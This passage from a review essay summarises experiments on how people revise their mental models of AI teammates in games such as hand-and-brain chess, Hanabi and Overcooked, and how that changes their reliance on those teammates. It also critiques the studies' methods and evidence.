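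Players who think they caused a failure have less reason to change their minds about the AI. In one study, all 117 players lost, but only 13% blamed the system alone for the mistakes, while 58% blamed both sides and 28% blamed only themselves. Afterwards, 94% could correctly describe what information the system had needed from them, yet many had expected it to do more than it could. Some thought its errors were deliberate, and one reported being "directed in the wrong direction intentionally".

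In Weitz and colleagues' study, misunderstandings took up 19% of the conversation. About 20% of them were never resolved, and in another 25% the player gave up on the original problem. The system matched players' messages against patterns the researchers had written. Its explanations could show a player that the system had the wrong colour for a switch, but not how to word a correction the system would recognise. The study had no group without explanations, so the researchers can't say whether the explanations helped.

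*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) reports an experiment on explainable AI (XAI) in which 38 people played four short sessions of Overcooked-AI. In this game, two cooks share a kitchen and try to serve as much soup as possible. The AI cook announced its next task in text to some players and aloud to others, and it was silent for the rest.

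The announcements made no significant difference to scores, which averaged 114 points with them and 125 without. Players who got announcements improved faster, by 9.3 points a session compared with 4.6, but this difference wasn't significant either, and they had more room to improve because they started lower. A straight line fitted to each group's results rises from about 100 to 128 points with announcements and from about 118 to 132 without. The announcements may have distracted players at first instead of teaching them anything. However, the study could reliably detect only large effects, and most players were experienced gamers who may have needed little help.

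Some players didn't notice the text until later sessions, one because they were watching the middle of the screen. Others noticed that the AI announced one task and then did another. The AI chose its task again at every moment, so an announcement could be out of date almost immediately. One player began watching what the AI did and ignoring what it announced. This was a sensible revision, but not the one the researchers had hoped for. Players who heard the announcements aloud felt a weaker bond with the AI (3.2 out of 7) than those who played with the silent version (4.7).

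Other experiments have had better results. Fernandes and Sardinha describe one in Minecraft, in which novices did better when the AI told them what it was doing, but not when it showed them its full decision tree, a chart of the rules it followed. Experts did worse with explanations, perhaps because these interrupted a routine that already worked. In another Overcooked experiment, pictures of the AI's predicted next moves improved coordination. Such pictures let a player anticipate the AI's moves without forming a mental model of it, so she may coordinate better without understanding the AI any better.

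Players who are busy cooking or flying have little time to think about an explanation. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) proposes giving explanations after the game instead, modeled on the debriefings in which human teams review what happened and why. Passcode players already learn the target word when a round ends, but a fuller review could also show how WordBot got from "calm" to "hectic" and whether their wrong guesses affected its hints.

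## How revision changes reliance on the AI

A player who has revised her mental model of an AI partner may still play as she did before. To play differently, she has to notice that her new belief applies to the current move, and she has to have an alternative. The guesser in Passcode doesn't have one.

Revision can also make a player rely on the AI more. A guesser who learns that WordBot gives opposites as hints can start using hints she would once have dismissed as mistakes.

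### Relying less or relying selectively

After seeing an AI make mistakes, a player can accept less of its advice overall, or reject it only in the kinds of cases where it tends to be wrong. For example, suppose an AI suggests an answer to each of 20 quiz questions, and the player either accepts it or gives her own. The AI gets 8 of the 10 questions about food right, and 4 of the 10 about places. Without the AI, the player would get 6 out of 10 right on either topic.

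| What the player does | AI's right answers accepted | AI's wrong answers accepted | Her own answers right | Total right out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 12 | 8 | None given | 12 |
| Accepts half the answers on each topic | 6 | 4 | 6 of 10 | 12 |
| Accepts answers about food only | 8 | 2 | 6 of 10 | 14 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 12 of 20 | 12 |

If a player and her AI partner are each right 60% of the time overall, her expected score is the same whether she accepts all of the AI's answers, a random half or none. She can raise it only by using what she has learned about where the AI goes wrong. Counting acceptances would not reveal this, because she accepts ten answers whether she picks them by topic or at random.

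Relying less on the AI on every topic can help if the AI is worse than the player overall. If the AI got only one question about places right, the player would score 12 by refusing all its answers and 9 by accepting them all. But she would do better still, scoring 14, if she accepted only its answers about food.

To rely on the AI selectively, a player has to know roughly where its error boundary lies and recognise which side a new case falls on. The worker who learned to override Marvin on small circles did both. The boundary also has to stay the same. If an update made the AI good at places and bad at food, a player who still accepted only its answers about food would get 10 right, two fewer than someone who had learned nothing about the AI.

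### Choosing roles in a chess game

In hand-and-brain chess, one partner, the "brain", names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the other, the "hand", chooses a legal move with a piece of that type. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2026) had 21 members of a chess club play a version in which they chose their role on every turn and an AI took the other.

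The AI was Maia, a chess program that learned to predict human moves and so makes humanlike mistakes. The researchers set it to a rating of 1500, the strength of an intermediate club player, but told participants only that their partner was an AI. After some practice positions, each participant played one full game with it against a computer opponent of about their own strength. Participants made 1,167 moves, 609 as the hand and 558 as the brain, and switched roles on 405 of them.

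The AI contributes half of the move in either role, so switching roles changes what a player relies on it for, not just how much. Before playing, 13 of the 21 players said they would rather be the brain with a weaker or equally strong partner, and 14 said they would rather be the hand with a much stronger one. A player who came to think less of the AI might therefore play the brain more often.

In interviews after the game, some players described limiting the damage the AI could do. One had lost a knight early on because of the AI and then preferred to be the brain, to limit the moves that it "could screw up in". Another named pieces with which the AI couldn't lose much. A player can rely on the AI selectively in this way without knowing where it goes wrong, as long as she knows where a mistake would do serious damage.

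Other players kept relying on the AI because they suspected there were reasons for its moves that they had missed. One said there was no time to judge the moves properly and that the AI might be looking further ahead. Another, puzzled by its choice of piece, wondered whether there was "some deeper reasoning I didn't think about".

Both responses could be sensible, depending on the player. Participants' ratings ranged from 400 (novice) to 2200 (advanced club player). When Maia makes a baffling move, novices have good reason to suspect that they have missed something, and advanced players that Maia has made a mistake. Nargund and colleagues don't compare the responses with the players' ratings, so it is unclear whether the players who deferred to Maia were the ones with good reason to.

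Some players tested the AI on turns where the best move seemed obvious. One chose to be the hand when the opponent was threatening to take an undefended piece, to see whether the AI would name that piece so the player could move it to safety. This kind of test is quick, but the player may lose the piece, and an AI that passes an easy test may still fail in a harder position.

Two players attributed the AI's mix of good and terrible moves to its intentions. One became convinced that it was playing worse on purpose, and the other decided that it could choose well but sometimes didn't. Both began to play defensively. The AI had nothing to gain by sabotaging its own side, so these revisions probably made the players' models less accurate, but they still changed how the players used the AI.

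The interviews don't show how common each response was. Players also switched roles for reasons that had little to do with the AI. Some let the AI name the piece when they had too many options to consider. When short of time, one player leaned towards the hand role and another towards the brain role.

Players made worse moves on turns when they switched. By a chess engine's evaluation, they lost an average of 79 hundredths of a pawn on these turns, compared with 60 on other turns. The loss was about 29% greater after adjusting for differences between players. Switching may have distracted players, or they may have switched when they were already struggling. Their eyes moved more widely around the board before a switch, which fits the second explanation, but the positions they faced were not significantly more critical.

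The researchers also used software to estimate surprise from players' faces and found no difference between turns with and without a switch, but they measured surprise after the opponent's move, not the AI partner's. The only evidence that the AI's unexpected moves changed how players relied on it is therefore what players remembered afterwards.

### Two advisers and one result

Chess players at least saw what their AI partner did on each turn. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* describes a game in which players had two AI advisers and often couldn't tell how well a decision had worked until several decisions later. The experiment, from Georgia Tech, appears to be the aircraft game that Parakh and colleagues planned.

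The 26 players in the analysis each commanded a naval force with five aircraft. Every minute, for up to seven minutes, DefenseAI recommended how many to send to protect the player's carrier and OffenseAI recommended how many to send against the enemy's. The player then had 30 seconds to decide.

Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defence. Players did best when they held their defenders back at first and then sent them out gradually, but DefenseAI favoured sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. OffenseAI favoured attacking early, and the timing of the attack affected scores less. A player with a good model of both advisers would therefore have concentrated on correcting DefenseAI.

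The researchers labelled each game by the player's strategy and looked at how it changed in the next game. After bad results, players who had attacked heavily or defended in DefenseAI's style often changed strategy, while very defensive players mostly kept theirs. The heavy attackers were much less likely to change after good results. Players also became more defensive after heavy losses than after big wins, but milder losses and wins made no significant difference.

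After a bad result, many players kept their defensive strategy but started attacking later. The researchers call this biased error attribution, because the change in attack timing mattered little and the defensive strategy was losing them points. The researchers conclude that players tended to blame the wrong adviser.

The records of play are weak evidence of which adviser players blamed. A player who attacks later departs from OffenseAI's advice, but the researchers suggest she may only want to keep some aircraft in reserve. Many players who had defended in DefenseAI's style abandoned it after a bad game, which looks more like blaming the right adviser, even if they didn't find the best alternative. After every game, the researchers asked players where each adviser had gone wrong, but have not yet analysed the answers.

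The researchers' standard for judging players is also uncertain. The "best" strategy is only the one that scored highest in the games they observed. They compared players' decisions with a sequence of recommendations that the advisers produced without a human player. Once a player departed from that sequence, the game and the advice changed, so players were not all responding to the same recommendations.

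The design made it especially hard to learn about the advisers from results. The researchers used poorly trained advisers in the easy games and fully trained ones in the others. Scores were generally higher in the easy games, so a player who judged the advisers by the final score would have tended to trust them most when they were least competent. The difficulty also changed from one game to the next, so players may sometimes have changed strategy because of a stronger or weaker enemy rather than the previous result.

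A Passcode player can check each hint against the target word. In the naval game, players could tell from a low score that something had gone wrong, but not which decision or whose advice was responsible.

### Liking a partner and relying on it

Players may also dislike a partner that confuses them. Researchers have studied this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players build five piles of cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees her partner's cards but not her own, and players can communicate only through a limited number of hints about a card's colour or number. A player often has to decide whether to rely on her partner by playing a hinted card without knowing exactly what it is.

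*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) reports on 29 adults who played three games with each of two AI partners without knowing which was which. SmartBot followed rules written by a programmer. Other-Play had learned the game by reinforcement learning, using a method intended to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

Team scores with the two AI partners, SmartBot and Other-Play, did not differ significantly, but players clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure. They found Other-Play unpredictable and untrustworthy, and disliked playing with it even when the team scored well, according to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*

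These players may still have relied on Other-Play. Someone who finds its hints baffling might play the cards it points to anyway, because she has nothing else to go on. Siu and colleagues compared attitudes and scores, but not how often players acted on hints. Scores alone don't show how much players relied on Other-Play, because its own good play could have made up for many ignored hints.

Scores rose from the first three games to the last three. But everyone changed partners in between, so the improvement probably came more from practice at Hanabi than from a better understanding of either AI.

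*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on which features of an AI's play predict how much people like it. The researchers first paired eight AI agents, including SmartBot and Other-Play, with each other to measure how each one played. They then tested the agents with 241 people and checked which measurements correlated with people's ratings.

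The team's final score again only weakly predicted which partners people liked. Better predictors included how varied an agent's actions were, how well it worked with other AI agents, and how often it made plainly good or plainly bad moves. A plainly bad move, such as playing a card the agent should know is unplayable, is an anomaly for almost anyone who understands the rules, whatever their mental model of the partner.

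Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, found that players rated two other Hanabi agents very differently. Ninety-four students played two games with each agent and two with another person, then rated how cooperative each partner had seemed on a scale from 1 to 6. The human averaged 4.1, a rule-based agent 3.7 and a learned agent 2.4. On the item closest to predictability, the human and the rule-based agent both scored 3.7, while the learned agent scored 2.3. But the learned agent had trained only with the rule-based one, and agents trained with a single partner usually play badly with anyone else. Students may have marked it down for playing badly as well as for being hard to predict.

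People can also dislike a partner they understand. In an experiment by Mayer, Song and colleagues (*Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025), a person and an AI chased moving targets on a screen and pooled their points. One of the five AI agents ignored the person and went after the most valuable targets. When targets were scarce, teams with this agent scored highest, yet players chose it over another agent only 20% of the time.

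Players said they understood this agent's intentions about as well as those of the other four, but they objected to how it shared the work. They preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own, and when targets were scarce they disliked agents that took targets the players were already chasing. Self-rated understanding is a weak test of a mental model, but there is no sign here that players disliked the agent because they couldn't predict it.

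A player's low opinion of an AI partner is therefore poor evidence of how she thinks the partner works or how much she relies on it. Her opinion may matter more outside the laboratory, where people can stop using a system they dislike. In these games, everyone had to keep playing with the partner they were given.

### After an apparently obvious mistake

If a player thinks the AI has made an obvious mistake, she may be less willing to follow its next piece of advice. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested for this reaction in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, using an experiment that was not a game. (DGP means data-generating process, here whatever produces the AI's advice.) They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's judgment of whether over or under 21 was more likely, and could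 then change their estimate. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

Participants received no feedback, so they could only judge for themselves whether the AI had made an obvious mistake. The researchers found 3,122 cases in which a participant was at least 90% sure of one answer, the AI gave the other, and the participant's confidence then changed by no more than five percentage points. They included a case only if the participant had changed an answer at least once before, to leave out people who had so far ignored the AI.

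After the AI appeared to make a mistake, participants changed their answer on the next photograph 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise. One apparent mistake seems to have roughly halved people's willingness to listen to the AI.

Most of this difference probably comes from differences between participants. Someone who rarely changes her answers when the AI contradicts her will produce many of these cases, and she will also rarely change her answer to the next photograph. Suppose one person changes 5% of her answers and another changes 40%, and neither is influenced by the previous photograph. Most of the apparent mistakes would come from the first person, so answers would change less often after a mistake even though the mistakes had no effect.

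Kovach and colleagues compared each participant with themselves, controlling for the round and for how closely the AI's advice matched the participant's first answer. The gap in how often people changed their answers shrank from about 11 percentage points to 0.7 and was no longer statistically significant. Their answers still moved a statistically significant 0.7 points less towards the AI's advice on a 100-point scale. The researchers call the controlled evidence mixed and the original pattern only suggestive.

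Many of the "mistakes" may also have been good advice, because the AI judged 76% of the photographs correctly, while participants' first answers were correct about 62% of the time. Participants generally did not dismiss the AI when it contradicted them. Those who first gave a person at most a 10% chance of being over 21 raised their estimate from about 3% to 32%, on average, when the AI disagreed.

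Even a clear drop in reliance after an apparent mistake would have shown only that participants relied on the AI less in general. They never found out which faces the AI got wrong, so they could not learn when to ignore it.

### Which studies measured both

A study can link a revised mental model to a change in reliance only if it measures both. Most of these studies measured only one, and several measured mainly whether people liked the AI.

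| Study | Evidence about the mental model | Evidence about reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nargund and colleagues, chess | Interviews after the game | Role chosen on every turn |
| *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, naval game | Answers after each game, not yet analysed | Changes in strategy, an indirect measure |
| Siu and colleagues, Hanabi, 2021 | Ratings of how well players understood the AI | None |
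| Siu and colleagues, Hanabi, 2025 | Ratings, including predictability | None |
| Attig and colleagues, Hanabi | Ratings, including predictability | None |
| Mayer and colleagues, moving targets | One rating of how well players understood the AI | None |
| Kovach and colleagues, photographs | Belief about the AI's accuracy, asked at the end | Movement towards the AI's advice |

The chess study has both kinds of evidence, but the players made the connection between them when they explained their choices afterwards. People can be wrong about why they did something, and a player who had just lost a knight could easily name the AI as the reason.

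Kovach and colleagues told a random half of the participants how accurate the AI was, overall and for each kind of advice. When the AI said "over 21", it was right 73% of the time. The informed participants put this figure at 71%, and the others put it at 65%. But the two groups adjusted their answers in much the same way, so a more accurate belief about the AI did not noticeably change how people used it.

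The change in belief may have been too small to matter. People who thought the AI was more accurate gave its advice more weight. The average weight was 0.34 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (following it fully). It was about 0.03 higher for every extra 10 points of believed accuracy, so a rise of six points would add only about 0.02.

Biswas and colleagues also measured both beliefs about the AI and reliance on it, and found that people delegated more often when they thought the AI was more likely to be right. But in their experiment and in the photograph study, the mental model was only an estimate of the AI's accuracy. This can explain why someone relies on an AI more or less overall, but not why they trust it about food and ignore it about places.

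The Marvin game comes closest to showing selective reliance, but its only evidence of what players believed is the same set of clicks used to measure their reliance.
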